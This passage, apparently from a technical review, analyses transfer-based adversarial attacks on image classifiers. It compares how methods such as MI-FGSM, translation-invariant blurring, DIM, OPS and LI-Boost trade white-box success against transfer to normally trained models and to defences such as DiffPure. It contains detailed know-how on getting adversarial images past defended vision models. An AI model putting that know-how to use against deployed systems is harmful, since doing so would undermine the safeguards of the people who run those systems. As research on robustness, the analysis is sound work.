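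The experiments by Demontis and colleagues fit this account. They trained each type of classifier twice, once with strong regularisation, which keeps a model simple, and once with weak regularisation or none. In the digit experiments, they trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images. Perturbations built on the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. The loss of the more complex surrogates also varied more from one training sample to another, which suggests that attacks on them exploited chance features of the sample.

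The simpler models were also harder to fool in the white-box setting, because their gradients were smaller. An attacker who switched to one of them as the surrogate would probably see white-box success fall and transfer rise, even with the same attack. A comparison of two attacks therefore has to use the same surrogate for both, or a difference between models will look like a weakness caused by the technique.

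In this analogy, it is less clear what a perturbation overfits to. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related normally trained models, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, or the transformers ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. It attributes this to related models learning very similar features. If so, a perturbation fitted closely to one model would also work well on related models, and fitting it less closely could reduce transfer to them while improving transfer to other models.

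### Different regions of the image

Dong and colleagues gave a more specific explanation, that defended models rely on different regions of the image than normally trained ones do. They also cited earlier work which found that the input gradients of defended models follow what people see in an image, while those of normally trained models look like noise.

*Defense That Attacks* partly agrees with the 2019 account. It used integrated gradients, which divides a prediction among the input pixels, and found that adversarially trained models rely more on meaningful parts of the object, while normally trained models concentrate on smaller areas. But the paper argues that this narrow focus ties a perturbation to one model and makes it less likely to fool a different architecture. Under the 2019 account, however, perturbations should transfer easily between normally trained models.

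*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) departs further from the older view. It compared which parts of the input each model was sensitive to under attack. The similarity was near zero between two models without robust training, and between one with it and one without. It was consistently positive only between two robust models.

These findings are probably compatible. The three normally trained models in the 2019 maps were all convolutional, and two came from the Inception family. Attention maps are also coarse. Two networks may both focus on the dog in a photograph but respond to different pixels of its fur, and an attacker who changes individual pixels needs them to respond to the same ones.

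This also weakens Dong and colleagues' reason for using a 7×7 kernel on normally trained targets. If the surrogate and a normally trained target have little in common at the level of pixels, the original step already works poorly on that target, and a transfer technique can improve on it a lot. The sharp trade-off in the five-pixel example depended on the two models agreeing on every sign. When the gradients already agree, changing the direction of the step adds little. Robust models do seem to agree, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that plain PGD transferred between them about as well on average as OPS, the strongest transfer attack in its other tests.

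### Low frequencies

Any image or perturbation can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and produce smooth patches, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Blurring a gradient removes mostly high frequencies. If defended models are weak mainly at low frequencies, blurring would help against them but make part of the attack ineffective against other models.

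*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) argued that denoising defences leave low frequencies largely unchanged. Its low-frequency attack, which queries the target model rather than transferring from another, got past JPEG compression and reduced colour depth far more often than the same attack with ordinary noise.

Sharma and colleagues tested the idea for white-box and transfer attacks by running MI-FGSM with only some frequencies allowed in the perturbation. In the main comparison they kept the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, about 18% of all components. As controls, they kept the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen components. Low frequencies always did best of the four, so the benefit doesn't come simply from searching a smaller space.

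How the restricted attack compared with ordinary MI-FGSM depended on the models:

- On NasNet, a normally trained network, it was weaker in the white-box setting.
- Between normally trained models, it didn't improve transfer.
- Against an adversarially trained model, with or without one of the top four defences from the NIPS contest in front of it, untargeted transfer improved substantially.
- In the white-box setting on the adversarially trained model, it helped with one step but not with ten.

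Smoothing the perturbation with a 7×7 Gaussian filter produced the same trends. Of the four explanations, this one has the most direct evidence of a trade-off, because the white-box loss and the gain on defended targets both appeared in the same set of experiments. The low-frequency attack was about equally strong against defended and undefended models, whereas ordinary MI-FGSM did far better against undefended ones. Sharma et al. conclude that most of the vulnerabilities the defences removed were outside the low frequencies. They leave open whether low-frequency robustness is hard to achieve or whether adversarial training rarely produces low-frequency examples.

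The effect did not appear on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Against an adversarially trained model, keeping only the lowest 8 frequencies in each direction cut white-box success from 54.6% to 37.0% and transfer from another adversarially trained model from 38.1% to 25.4%. Transfer from a normally trained surrogate stayed at 14.4%, hardly above the 12.9% of clean images that the target already misclassified.

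Later studies support parts of this explanation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) measured the frequencies of PGD perturbations on two versions of the same ImageNet transformer. The perturbations for the normally trained version used middle frequencies more than those for the adversarially trained version. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) builds its perturbations with an image generator's decoder. They are concentrated at low frequencies and transfer well across architectures, but the low frequencies may not be why they transfer, because the decoder also changes other properties of the perturbation.

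Other papers argue against concentrating only on low frequencies. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) claims that adversarially trained models are more robust at low frequencies, so it amplifies high ones to attack defended models. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because this attack changes the frequencies of the images on which it computes gradients and doesn't force the perturbation itself to be high-frequency. One reason given in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) is that normally trained models are more sensitive to high-frequency changes.

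According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), convolutional networks are vulnerable to middle and high frequencies, and transformers to low and middle ones. Blurring should then weaken an attack on a convolutional surrogate but help it transfer to a transformer. But in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding the translation-invariant blur to MI-FGSM lowered success on three of the four transformers. In vision-language models, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found low-frequency and high-frequency PGD almost equally effective.

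The 2019 result therefore looks sound for the defences tested, but it doesn't give a general rule about which frequencies transfer. *Frame the adversary* (2026), which proposes its own frequency-based attack, still says it is unclear whether and how attacks should rely on particular frequencies.

### Flat regions of the loss

The surrogate's loss is like a landscape over all the images within the budget, and the target's loss is like a distorted copy of it. An adversarial image on a narrow peak may land on low ground in the copy, while one in the middle of a broad plateau will probably still be high up. On this account, attackers should look for places where the loss is high and flat.

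Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe two ways of measuring flatness around an adversarial image $x'$. Both consider every image $x''$ within a small radius $\xi$ of it. In terms of the loss $J$, they are

$$\Psi_0(x')=\max_{x''}\big[J(x',y)-J(x'',y)\big],\qquad \Psi_1(x')=\xi\,\max_{x''}\|\nabla J(x'',y)\|_2 .$$

The first is the largest drop in loss near $x'$, and the second depends on the steepest slope near $x'$. Small values mean that the loss is nearly flat there. An attacker can then maximise $J(x',y)-\lambda\Psi(x')$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to flatness.

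This gives another argument for a white-box cost. Let $x^*$ be the image with the highest surrogate loss within the budget and $x_\lambda$ the image that maximises the new objective. By definition, $J(x_\lambda,y)$ cannot exceed $J(x^*,y)$. The loss given up is limited, though:

$$J(x^*,y)-J(x_\lambda,y)\le\lambda\big(\Psi(x^*)-\Psi(x_\lambda)\big).$$

The attacker gives up at most $\lambda$ times the improvement in flatness in surrogate loss. Unlike the argument about the best small step, this one holds for a budget of any size. But it assumes that both attacks find their true maximum, which ten gradient steps don't guarantee. If the flatness term steers the attack away from a poor local peak, the surrogate's final loss could still rise. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) treats the trade-off between flatness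 and loss as a practical problem, because an attack that pursues flatness also has to keep the loss high enough to succeed.

Good evidence links flatness to transfer. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the two best gradient-based attacks on average, MEF and PGN, search for flat regions. The reason for the link is less certain. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, acknowledges that the link lacked a theoretical analysis. An attack that tolerates small changes to the image, as flatness implies, may not tolerate a change of model. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) offers a theory connecting flatness and transfer, provided that the difference between surrogate and target is controlled. Its attack therefore searches for points that are flat on several different surrogates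 at once.

Zhang and colleagues add that both measures can mislead. An attack may settle on a small level patch surrounded by steep drops, which they call deceptive flatness, and still overfit the surrogate. They propose a weighted sum of the two measures and use it to derive a bound on the target's loss. Part of their evidence is weak. They show that models with a higher loss on the adversarial images are fooled more often, but that is close to what a high loss means and is little evidence about flatness.

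*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), the source of MEF, has the clearest test of the correlation, and reports a very strong rank correlation between flatness on the surrogate and success on other models. But every adversarial image in that test fooled its surrogate, so the white-box success rate can't show whether flatter attacks are weaker on the surrogate. Any weakness could appear only in the surrogate's loss, or at a perturbation budget small enough for some of the attacks to fail.

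## How much white-box success do transfer attacks give up?

Most transfer attacks lose three percentage points or less of white-box success in the usual test. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes the surrogate among its targets, and most white-box success rates are just below 100%. A few attacks lose more, while the one that transfers best loses almost nothing. But a large loss of strength could leave the success rate nearly unchanged, because the attacks that these techniques build on already fool the surrogate on almost every image.

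### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran about a hundred attacks with the same setup as FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, usually generating them on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, shrunk from 299 to 224 pixels across. The targets were the five defences and eight normally trained models, of which four were convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four were transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

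Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks for ten steps and targeted ones for 300, both with a step size of 1.6/255. They added input transformations, new losses, changes to the surrogate and ensemble techniques to MI-FGSM, unless a method had its own step rule. MI-FGSM alone fooled ResNet-50 on all but one of the images (99.9%), so an added technique could lower the white-box rate much more than it could raise it.

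The number of steps may also matter. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. One step in the opposite direction leaves it at 12.8. Attacks that compute gradients on randomly altered images probably reverse direction more often, so they may finish with a smaller perturbation than MI-FGSM. 300 steps are more than enough for them to use the whole budget.

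### Untargeted attacks on ResNet-50

The benchmark has 45 iterative attacks that change the gradient steps or transform the input. Of these, 41 fooled ResNet-50 on at least 97% of images. The table lists the four exceptions and some attacks for comparison, including NAA, which uses a feature loss. The last column averages results over the other twelve models, both defended and undefended.

| Attack | What it does | ResNet-50 (white-box) | Mean of the other twelve models |
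|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | takes one gradient step | 49.2% | 29% |
| I-FGSM | takes ten gradient steps | 99.6% | 22% |
| MI-FGSM | adds momentum | 99.9% | 33% |
| Translation-invariant attack | blurs the gradient | 97.8% | 34% |
| GAA | combines gradients from nearby images | 95.5% | 64% |
| MFI | mixes in high frequencies from other images | 95.2% | 66% |
| AITL | lets a trained network choose the transformations | 94.5% | 66% |
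| DeCoWA | warps the image | 92.6% | 73% |
| NAA | suppresses important internal features | 84.7% | 37% |
| L2T | learns which transformations to combine | 99.5% | 75% |
| MEF | looks for flat regions of the loss | 99.3% | 76% |
| OPS | applies many random transformations and perturbations | 99.8% | 90% |

DeCoWA loses the most white-box success of the 45. It failed on 74 images against ResNet-50, the model whose gradients it used, compared with one for MI-FGSM. It fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, on 98.7% of images. MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on only 57.9%, which suggests that DeCoWA's result isn't just due to VGG-16 being easier to fool. Computing gradients on warped images seems to have made the perturbation much less specific to ResNet-50.

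GAA, MFI and AITL also transfer well, so the four attacks with the lowest white-box rates in this group are all strong transfer attacks. Twelve attacks fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but the one that transferred best, Admix, averaged only 53% on the other models. This pattern fits a trade-off, but several of the twelve are small variations on momentum and may transfer less well because they do less to improve transfer.

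The trade-off is also avoidable, at least at this budget. OPS transferred far better than any other of the 45 attacks and still fooled ResNet-50 on all but two images. MEF and L2T transferred slightly better than DeCoWA and lost less than one point of white-box success.

The translation-invariant blur lowered MI-FGSM's white-box rate by 2.1 points, or 21 images, too many to be chance. The 2019 appendix reports no such loss for iterative attacks with a 7×7 kernel. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) shifted the images themselves because they found this more effective than blurring the gradient. This is further evidence that the blur is not a close substitute for the sum over shifted images from which Dong and colleagues derived it.

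NAA had the lowest white-box success rate of any iterative untargeted attack on an unaltered ResNet-50, and its transfer success was also low, with a mean of 37% on the other models. It attacks the surrogate's internal features instead of its classification loss, so it targets the final prediction less directly. But attacks on features can still have high white-box success rates. FIA, which also weights features by their importance, reached 98.0%, and P2FA reached 100%.

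NAA's 84.7% may come partly from too few steps or unsuitable settings. When Li and colleagues tuned each attack separately for each surrogate, ran 100 steps and averaged the results over ten surrogates, NAA transferred best of the comparable methods they added to I-FGSM. The 84.7% is therefore not good evidence of how much white-box success is usually lost by attacking features.

### Attacks that change the surrogate

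Some techniques keep the attack unchanged and train a better surrogate for it. Wang and colleagues used separately trained surrogates for MTA, DSM, AGS and QAA, while DRA fine-tunes an existing model. For example, MTA trains a new model so that images built on it will fool a set of ordinary models. The attacker uses the new model's gradients, but the benchmark tests the images on the standard ResNet-50.

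| Method | Standard ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| MTA | 68.7% | 89.8% |
| AGS | 74.1% | 86.5% |
| QAA | 76.3% | 90.7% |
| DSM | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| DRA | 94.3% | 96.8% |

The ResNet-50 rates are transfer rates, so they don't show a heavy loss of white-box success, as they would for ordinary attacks. All five methods did better on VGG-16. The benchmark doesn't include the true white-box rates, which are measured on the altered surrogates, so MTA might still fool its own surrogate every time.

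Some attacks that train a network to generate the perturbation have the same problem. DSVA trains its generator on features from two self-supervised transformers, so its 68.0% on ResNet-50 is also a transfer rate.

Techniques that change only the backward pass are different, because the model that classifies the image stays the same. SGM takes more of the gradient from the shortcuts that skip layers in a residual network, and LinBP computes the gradient as if certain nonlinear functions were linear. Both fooled ResNet-50 on 100% of images, even though neither follows the surrogate's true gradient. BPA, which replaces the derivatives of several functions with smoother ones, fooled it on 96.2%.

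For attacks designed for transformers, ViT is the surrogate, so its column gives the white-box success rate. Eight of the ten attacks scored above 99% and one scored 95.3%. The tenth, SETR, scored 66.3%, but it trains its own surrogate, so its result isn't comparable. The benchmark has no MI-FGSM result with ViT as the surrogate, so there is no baseline for measuring how much white-box success each technique gave up.

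### One step against many

FGSM fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on only half as many images as I-FGSM did, but it fooled all twelve other models more often. It also fooled VGG-16 more often (54.6%) than it fooled ResNet-50. An attack can therefore be much weaker on its surrogate and still transfer better.

The observation goes back at least to 2017, when the paper that introduced MI-FGSM reported the same reversal between Inception v3 and Inception v4. In 2020, Zou and colleagues mentioned it in passing as a known fact about iterative attacks. The usual explanation is that these attacks overfit to the surrogate, and momentum reduces this overfitting. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MI-FGSM beat FGSM on the surrogate and on eleven of the other twelve models.

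Research on targeted attacks reached almost the opposite conclusion about extra steps. *On Success and Simplicity* argued that simple targeted attacks transfer surprisingly well if they run for enough iterations, and that researchers had missed this because they usually stopped after a few. The paper also recommended a simple loss based on the target label's logit.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) examined why the choice of loss makes a difference. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the target label's logit on ResNet-50 and its lead over the other labels rose quickly in the first few iterations. With the logit loss, both kept growing, and the images transferred much better to VGG-16. So extra iterations can improve transfer if the loss keeps increasing the target logit and its lead.

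FGSM may also transfer better than I-FGSM partly because it changes the image more. Its single step moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, while an iterative attack often moves pixels by less. In Zou and colleagues' experiments with a budget of 16, ten steps of TI-DIM changed each pixel value by 10.46 on average. Larger perturbations usually do more damage to an unknown model, so some of the advantage attributed to less overfitting could come from perturbation size.

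But the size of the change isn't the only factor in an attack's success. When Zou and colleagues replaced TI-DIM's sign function and momentum rule, the average change fell to 7.86, but the success rate against six defences still rose slightly. Knowing the average change for FGSM and I-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark would help, since a comparison at equal size would separate the two explanations.

### What a rate near 100% can hide

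When success rates are this close to 100%, the size of a loss may depend on the baseline attack's success rate. The translation-invariant blur lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 2.1 points from 99.9% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but by 12.1 points from 94.9% in Liu and Wang's test on ResNet-50. Liu and Wang used a 15×15 kernel, and the benchmark may have used a smaller one, so the baseline success rates may not explain the whole difference.

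Repeating the white-box comparison at several smaller budgets, with fewer steps, or on a robust surrogate could show how much white-box success transfer attacks give up. No benchmark appears to include such a comparison for the current attacks. Li and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255 but did not report results on the surrogate. Even if they had, most white-box rates would probably have been close to 100% because they ran the attacks for 100 steps.

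Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared transfer attacks at different budgets in *BlackboxBench* and found that FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA generally need larger budgets to keep their strong performance. This result concerns transfer, so it doesn't establish a loss of white-box success. But the rates at which FIA and IAA fooled ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark, 98.0% and 100% of images, could well fall at a budget of 4/255.

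A test where white-box success is further from 100% could show a gain as well as a loss. On adversarially trained models, Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency restriction weakened the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 but strengthened a one-step attack on ImageNet. These results may not carry over to newer techniques such as OPS.

A more robust version of the same surrogate would be a small improvement. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet weights in the torchvision library because stronger data augmentation has made those models more robust. Using them would probably lower the white-box success rates a little and make differences between attacks easier to see.

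### Targeted attacks

Reaching a chosen label is harder than causing any error, so targeted results can reveal weaknesses that untargeted ones hide. Wang and colleagues ran several attacks both ways on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeCoWA | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| STM | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| BSR | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| L2T | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 84.4% |
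| BFA | 98.4% | 24.8% |
| ILPD | 97.9% | 14.2% |

DeCoWA lost the most white-box success of the 45 attacks in the untargeted test, which ran for ten steps, but it reached its chosen label on every image in the targeted test, which ran for 300. Targeted attacks are harder, so DeCoWA should have done even worse there if warping the image made it inherently weak on its surrogate. The untargeted loss probably came from stopping after ten steps, and an attacker could recover most of it by running the attack longer. An untargeted run with 300 steps would settle this, since the two tests differ in both the goal and the number of steps.

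OPS showed the opposite pattern. It lost almost no white-box success in the untargeted test, but in the targeted test it failed to produce the target label on 156 of the 1,000 images, even with 300 steps. It was also the only targeted attack in the benchmark that often succeeded against all five defences. L2T kept its perfect white-box score and transferred much better than OPS to normally trained models, but it almost never succeeded against four of the defences. This is the benchmark's best evidence that an attack can trade white-box strength for success against defences, but it comes from a single attack.

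BFA and ILPD are untargeted methods that Wang and colleagues included for reference, and disrupting a network's features doesn't by itself make it predict a particular label. The two methods' targeted images did even worse on almost every other model, so their low white-box success has little to do with a trade-off.

Most methods designed for targeted attacks kept high white-box success rates on ResNet-50, the surrogate model. The Everywhere attack, which aims at the target label in many small regions of the image, succeeded 99.8% of the time, and CFM, which mixes in features from clean images, succeeded 99.1% of the time. SU succeeded 100% of the time on the surrogate but transferred much worse than either, and Wang and colleagues consider it overfitted to that model.

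IDAA's white-box success rate on ResNet-50 was only 34.3%, but it still beat SU on all seven other normally trained models. If the figure is right, IDAA repeats the pattern seen with FGSM, in which a weak white-box attack transfers better than a perfect one. The results for Everywhere and CFM show that transfer attacks don't have to lose this much white-box success.

The benchmark's result for the Logit attack looks wrong. The attack reached the chosen label on ResNet-50 only 57.2% of the time, and a related method, Logit Margin, did so 56.5% of the time. *Logit Margin Matters* found that the Logit attack keeps increasing the target label's lead over other labels on the same surrogate, so it should eventually reach that label on nearly every image. The low rate may come from the way the benchmark implemented the attack. The rate remains unverified and shouldn't count as evidence that transfer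 attacks give up white-box success.

### Ensemble attacks

For the untargeted ensemble tests, Wang and colleagues used the four convolutional networks together, so each attack has four white-box success rates, one per network. The plain ensemble attack fooled each network at least 99.4% of the time, which again left little room for improvement.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 |
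|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SVRE | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| AdaEA | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| SMER | 96.4% | 95.0% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| CWA | 87.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

SMER and CWA each lost roughly three to four points of white-box success on average. SMER, which builds its perturbation from one surrogate at a time and uses reinforcement learning to set the weights, lost a little on all four models. CWA, which searches for flat regions where the models' local optima lie close together, fooled three of the models almost every time, and nearly all its loss was on ResNet-50. An average over the ensemble would hide this difference, so white-box success needs to be reported separately for each model.

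These drops in white-box success didn't come with better transfer. On all four transformers, CWA did worse than the plain ensemble, and SMER did almost the same. Searching for regions that suit every surrogate might help with more steps or a different set of models, but in this test it weakened the attack in both the white-box and transfer settings.

The targeted results for two ensemble attacks, SVRE and AdaEA, are too strange to use. SVRE reached its chosen label on ResNet-50 only 9.2% of the time, though it fooled the same model on 98.8% of images in the untargeted test. AdaEA reached its label 19.9% of the time on ResNet-50 and 0.5% on VGG-16. Nothing in either method obviously explains such low rates, and both results remain unverified. Even the plain ensemble reached its label on VGG-16 only 40.4% of the time, compared with at least 98.9% on the other three convolutional networks. Until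 someone reproduces these results, we don't know how much white-box success targeted ensembles give up, if any.

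## Do gains against defended models cost success against normally trained ones?

The translation-invariant blur can raise success against defended models while lowering it against normally trained ones, but most techniques that help against defences also help against normally trained models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding the blur to MI-FGSM raised the mean success rate over five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%, but lowered the mean over seven normally trained models from 34.3% to 31.1%.

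### The blur, target by target

The surrogate is ResNet-50 in both cases, and TI-MI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with the blur added.

| Target | Role | MI-FGSM | TI-MI-FGSM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | normally trained | 57.9% | 57.9% | 0.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | normally trained | 53.4% | 46.9% | −6.5 |
| Inception v3 | normally trained | 37.4% | 38.9% | +1.5 |
| ViT | normally trained | 14.5% | 15.3% | +0.8 |
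| PiT | normally trained | 22.5% | 16.5% | −6.0 |
| Visformer | normally trained | 26.2% | 23.2% | −3.0 |
| Swin | normally trained | 28.1% | 19.0% | −9.1 |
| Adversarially trained model | defended | 40.6% | 41.7% | +1.1 |
| HGD | defended | 17.9% | 25.4% | +7.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | defended | 27.4% | 32.5% | +5.1 |
| NRP | defended | 58.5% | 56.6% | −1.9 |
| DiffPure | defended | 13.3% | 32.3% | +19.0 |

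Most of the loss is on Swin, MobileNet-v2 and PiT. On Swin, the success rate fell by nearly a third. If each attack had used its own random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of a difference would be about two percentage points. The losses on these three models are roughly three to five times that, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The changes on Inception v3, ViT and Visformer are too small to interpret.

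The loss in attack success doesn't depend simply on whether the target is a transformer. Success fell by 6.5 points against MobileNet-v2, a convolutional network, but didn't fall against ViT, a transformer.

The gain against defences is just as uneven. Well over half of it comes from DiffPure, and mean success against the other four defences rises by only three points. DiffPure adds random noise, which probably destroys fine patterns more thoroughly than smooth ones, and that would favour a blurred perturbation. NRP also cleans the image, but blurring the perturbation didn't help against it.

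The mean success rate across the benchmark's thirteen models, including the surrogate, hides this trade-off because it rises slightly, from 38.3% to 38.8%. Wang and colleagues single out the translation-invariant attack as a case where results on normally trained models and defences differ.

The blur's large gain on VGG-16 in the 2019 appendix may have come from shrinking the images. In the benchmark, where the surrogate and VGG-16 both take 224-pixel images, the gain disappears. This supports the image-size explanation, although the benchmark also uses a different surrogate.

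### The same blur on a stronger attack

Wang and colleagues describe the kernel as Gaussian but don't give its size with the description, and they leave detailed settings to their code library. Liu and Wang used a 15×15 kernel and point to the same library, so 15×15 is the more likely size for the benchmark too, though this is unconfirmed. If the benchmark used 15×15, it provides the test that Dong and colleagues left out in 2019, when they switched to a 7×7 kernel for normally trained targets. If it used 7×7, its result conflicts with theirs more directly.

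Liu and Wang also used a ResNet-50 surrogate, but in their own tests the blur slightly raised MI-FGSM's mean success over eight other normally trained models, from 28.2% to 29.6%. Success against Swin rose by 1.2 points, whereas in the benchmark it fell by 9.1.

Liu and Wang used 5,000 images, while the benchmark used 1,000, and they counted any changed prediction as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong. Their ResNet-50 probably had different weights, since MI-FGSM fooled it less often than it fooled the benchmark's. Different weights produce different gradients, which could change how much the blur helps or hurts.

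A second comparison in the same paper points the other way. Liu and Wang propose a technique called LI-Boost, which also relies on shifts but moves only the perturbation and leaves the clean image in place. With $T_{ij}$ for a shift by $i$ and $j$ pixels, as before, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[J(x+T_{ij}(\delta),y)\big].$$

At each step, LI-Boost draws 30 random shifts of up to six pixels in each direction and averages the gradients instead of replacing the average with a blur.

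Liu and Wang added LI-Boost to the blurred attack, found that it improved transfer, and concluded that the two techniques complement each other. But their tables also allow the opposite comparison, in which LI-Boost is already present and the blur is the addition:

| Attack before the blur | Surrogate | Mean on other normally trained models, no blur | With the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 28.2% | 29.6% |
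| MI-FGSM | four convolutional networks | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| MI-FGSM with LI-Boost | ResNet-50 | 41.6% | 34.1% |
| MI-FGSM with LI-Boost | four convolutional networks | 76.4% | 62.9% |

Adding the blur to LI-Boost lowers success on every unseen normally trained model, with either surrogate, so an attacker targeting these models would do much better to leave the blur out. LI-Boost does improve attacks that already use the blur.

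How much the blur lowers success against normally trained models therefore seems to depend on the attack it is added to. The blur averages neighbouring gradient entries, which may help an attack whose gradient varies erratically from pixel to pixel. An attack that has already averaged out much of that variation has less to gain, and the blur still discards detail. In the 2019 appendix, on most normally trained targets, the blur helped MI-FGSM a little but did not help DIM, which fits this explanation. Zou and colleagues' choice of a smaller kernel for an attack that preserves more of the gradient also fits.

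Liu and Wang don't report the blurred attack's success against defences, so we can't tell from their results whether the loss on normally trained models came with a gain against defended ones. Their results do suggest that a single test with MI-FGSM may understate how much adding the blur lowers a modern attack's success on normally trained models.

### The patch-wise attack

Gao and colleagues' patch-wise attack, PI-FGSM, is the other attack in the benchmark that applies a fixed kernel. Its results look like another case of the same trade:

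| Mean success rate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | TI-MI-FGSM | PI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 29.3% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 64.0% |
| Four transformers | 12.3% | 22.8% | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Five defences | 24.6% | 31.5% | 37.7% | 42.2% |

PI-FGSM does better than MI-FGSM against all five defences, with the largest gains on DiffPure (25.0 points) and HGD (17.4). It does worse on the transformers Swin (by 7.5 points), PiT (5.6) and Visformer (0.9). The blur also does worse on these three. But PI-FGSM's gains on convolutional networks, including 20.5 points on Inception v3, raise its mean success rate over all seven normally trained models to 38.7%, which is higher than MI-FGSM's.

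MI-FGSM is the wrong baseline for judging the kernel, though. The patch-wise step is

$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv}+\beta\,\tfrac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)+\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(W*C_t)\Big\},$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient, $\beta$ enlarges the step, $C_t$ is the part of the accumulated change that exceeds the budget, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the attack pushes the neighbouring pixels. This formula contains no momentum. Going from MI-FGSM to PI-FGSM therefore adds a kernel and larger steps but also removes momentum, and any of these changes could cause the loss on transformers.

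I-FGSM is the closer baseline, and PI-FGSM beats it on all twelve targets. The gains are smallest on the adversarially trained model (2.4 points), Swin (4.9) and PiT (5.2). The patch-wise technique helps less than momentum on these two transformers, where adding momentum alone to I-FGSM gains 12.4 points on Swin and 10.8 on PiT.

### Techniques that help in both groups

In the benchmark, gains against defences do not usually come at the expense of success against normally trained models. All nineteen input transformations have a higher mean success rate than MI-FGSM against the defences, and all but the translation-invariant attack also have a higher mean against the seven normally trained models.

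The table compares some of them, along with two attacks that compute the gradient differently. GRA averages gradients from nearby points and takes smaller steps on pixels where the update direction keeps reversing. PGN searches for flat regions of the loss.

| Attack | Mean of seven normally trained models | Mean of five defences |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| TI-MI-FGSM | 31.1% | 37.7% |
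| DIM | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| MFI | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| GRA | 71.7% | 56.6% |
| PGN | 75.7% | 57.8% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 54.3% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 82.0% |

GRA, PGN and OPS each beat MI-FGSM on all twelve targets. DIM beats it on eleven and scores 0.2 points lower on the other, NRP, a difference of two images.

DIM is the most useful comparison for the blur because both are simple additions from 2019 or earlier that need only one gradient per step. They gain about equally against defences on average, but DIM also gains almost 17 points on normally trained models. An attacker who knows nothing about the target would be better off with DIM, but the blur works better against targets that use random noise. The blurred attack fooled DiffPure on 32.3% of images, compared with 19.9% for DIM, and it also did better against randomised smoothing. Among the defences, DIM's advantage is mostly on HGD.

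Liu and Wang tested LI-Boost more broadly, adding it to eighteen attacks built on a single surrogate and running each against eight normally trained models and nine defences. LI-Boost raised the success rate of every attack on every target, 306 comparisons in all. MI-FGSM's mean success rate rose from 28.2% to 41.6% on the normally trained models and from 21.4% to 28.1% on the defences.

The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, but the consistency of the results is hard to explain by selective reporting of targets. The consistency also suggests that making a perturbation less sensitive to position doesn't in itself hurt transfer to normally trained models. The translation-invariant attack's problem may come from the blur it uses in place of the shifts.

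LI-Boost also takes more computation, increasing MI-FGSM's time per image from 0.37 to 2.97 seconds. Liu and Wang tested whether the extra gradients alone could explain the improvement by running plain MI-FGSM for 300 steps, which uses as many gradients as ten steps of LI-Boost. Transfer barely improved and sometimes got worse, falling from 34.5% to 30.4% on Inception v3. An attacker with limited computation may still prefer the blur, which adds almost none, but DIM also adds little and can help in both groups.

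### When the rankings reverse

An attack can improve against both normally trained and defended models and still rank differently in each group. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing the gradient, beats MFI by 13 points on normally trained models (84.5% to 71.3%), but MFI leads by three points on defended models (57.5% to 54.3%).

| Target | BSR | MFI |
|---|---|---|
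| VGG-16 | 96.8% | 84.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| Inception v3 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| ViT | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| PiT | 79.9% | 62.2% |
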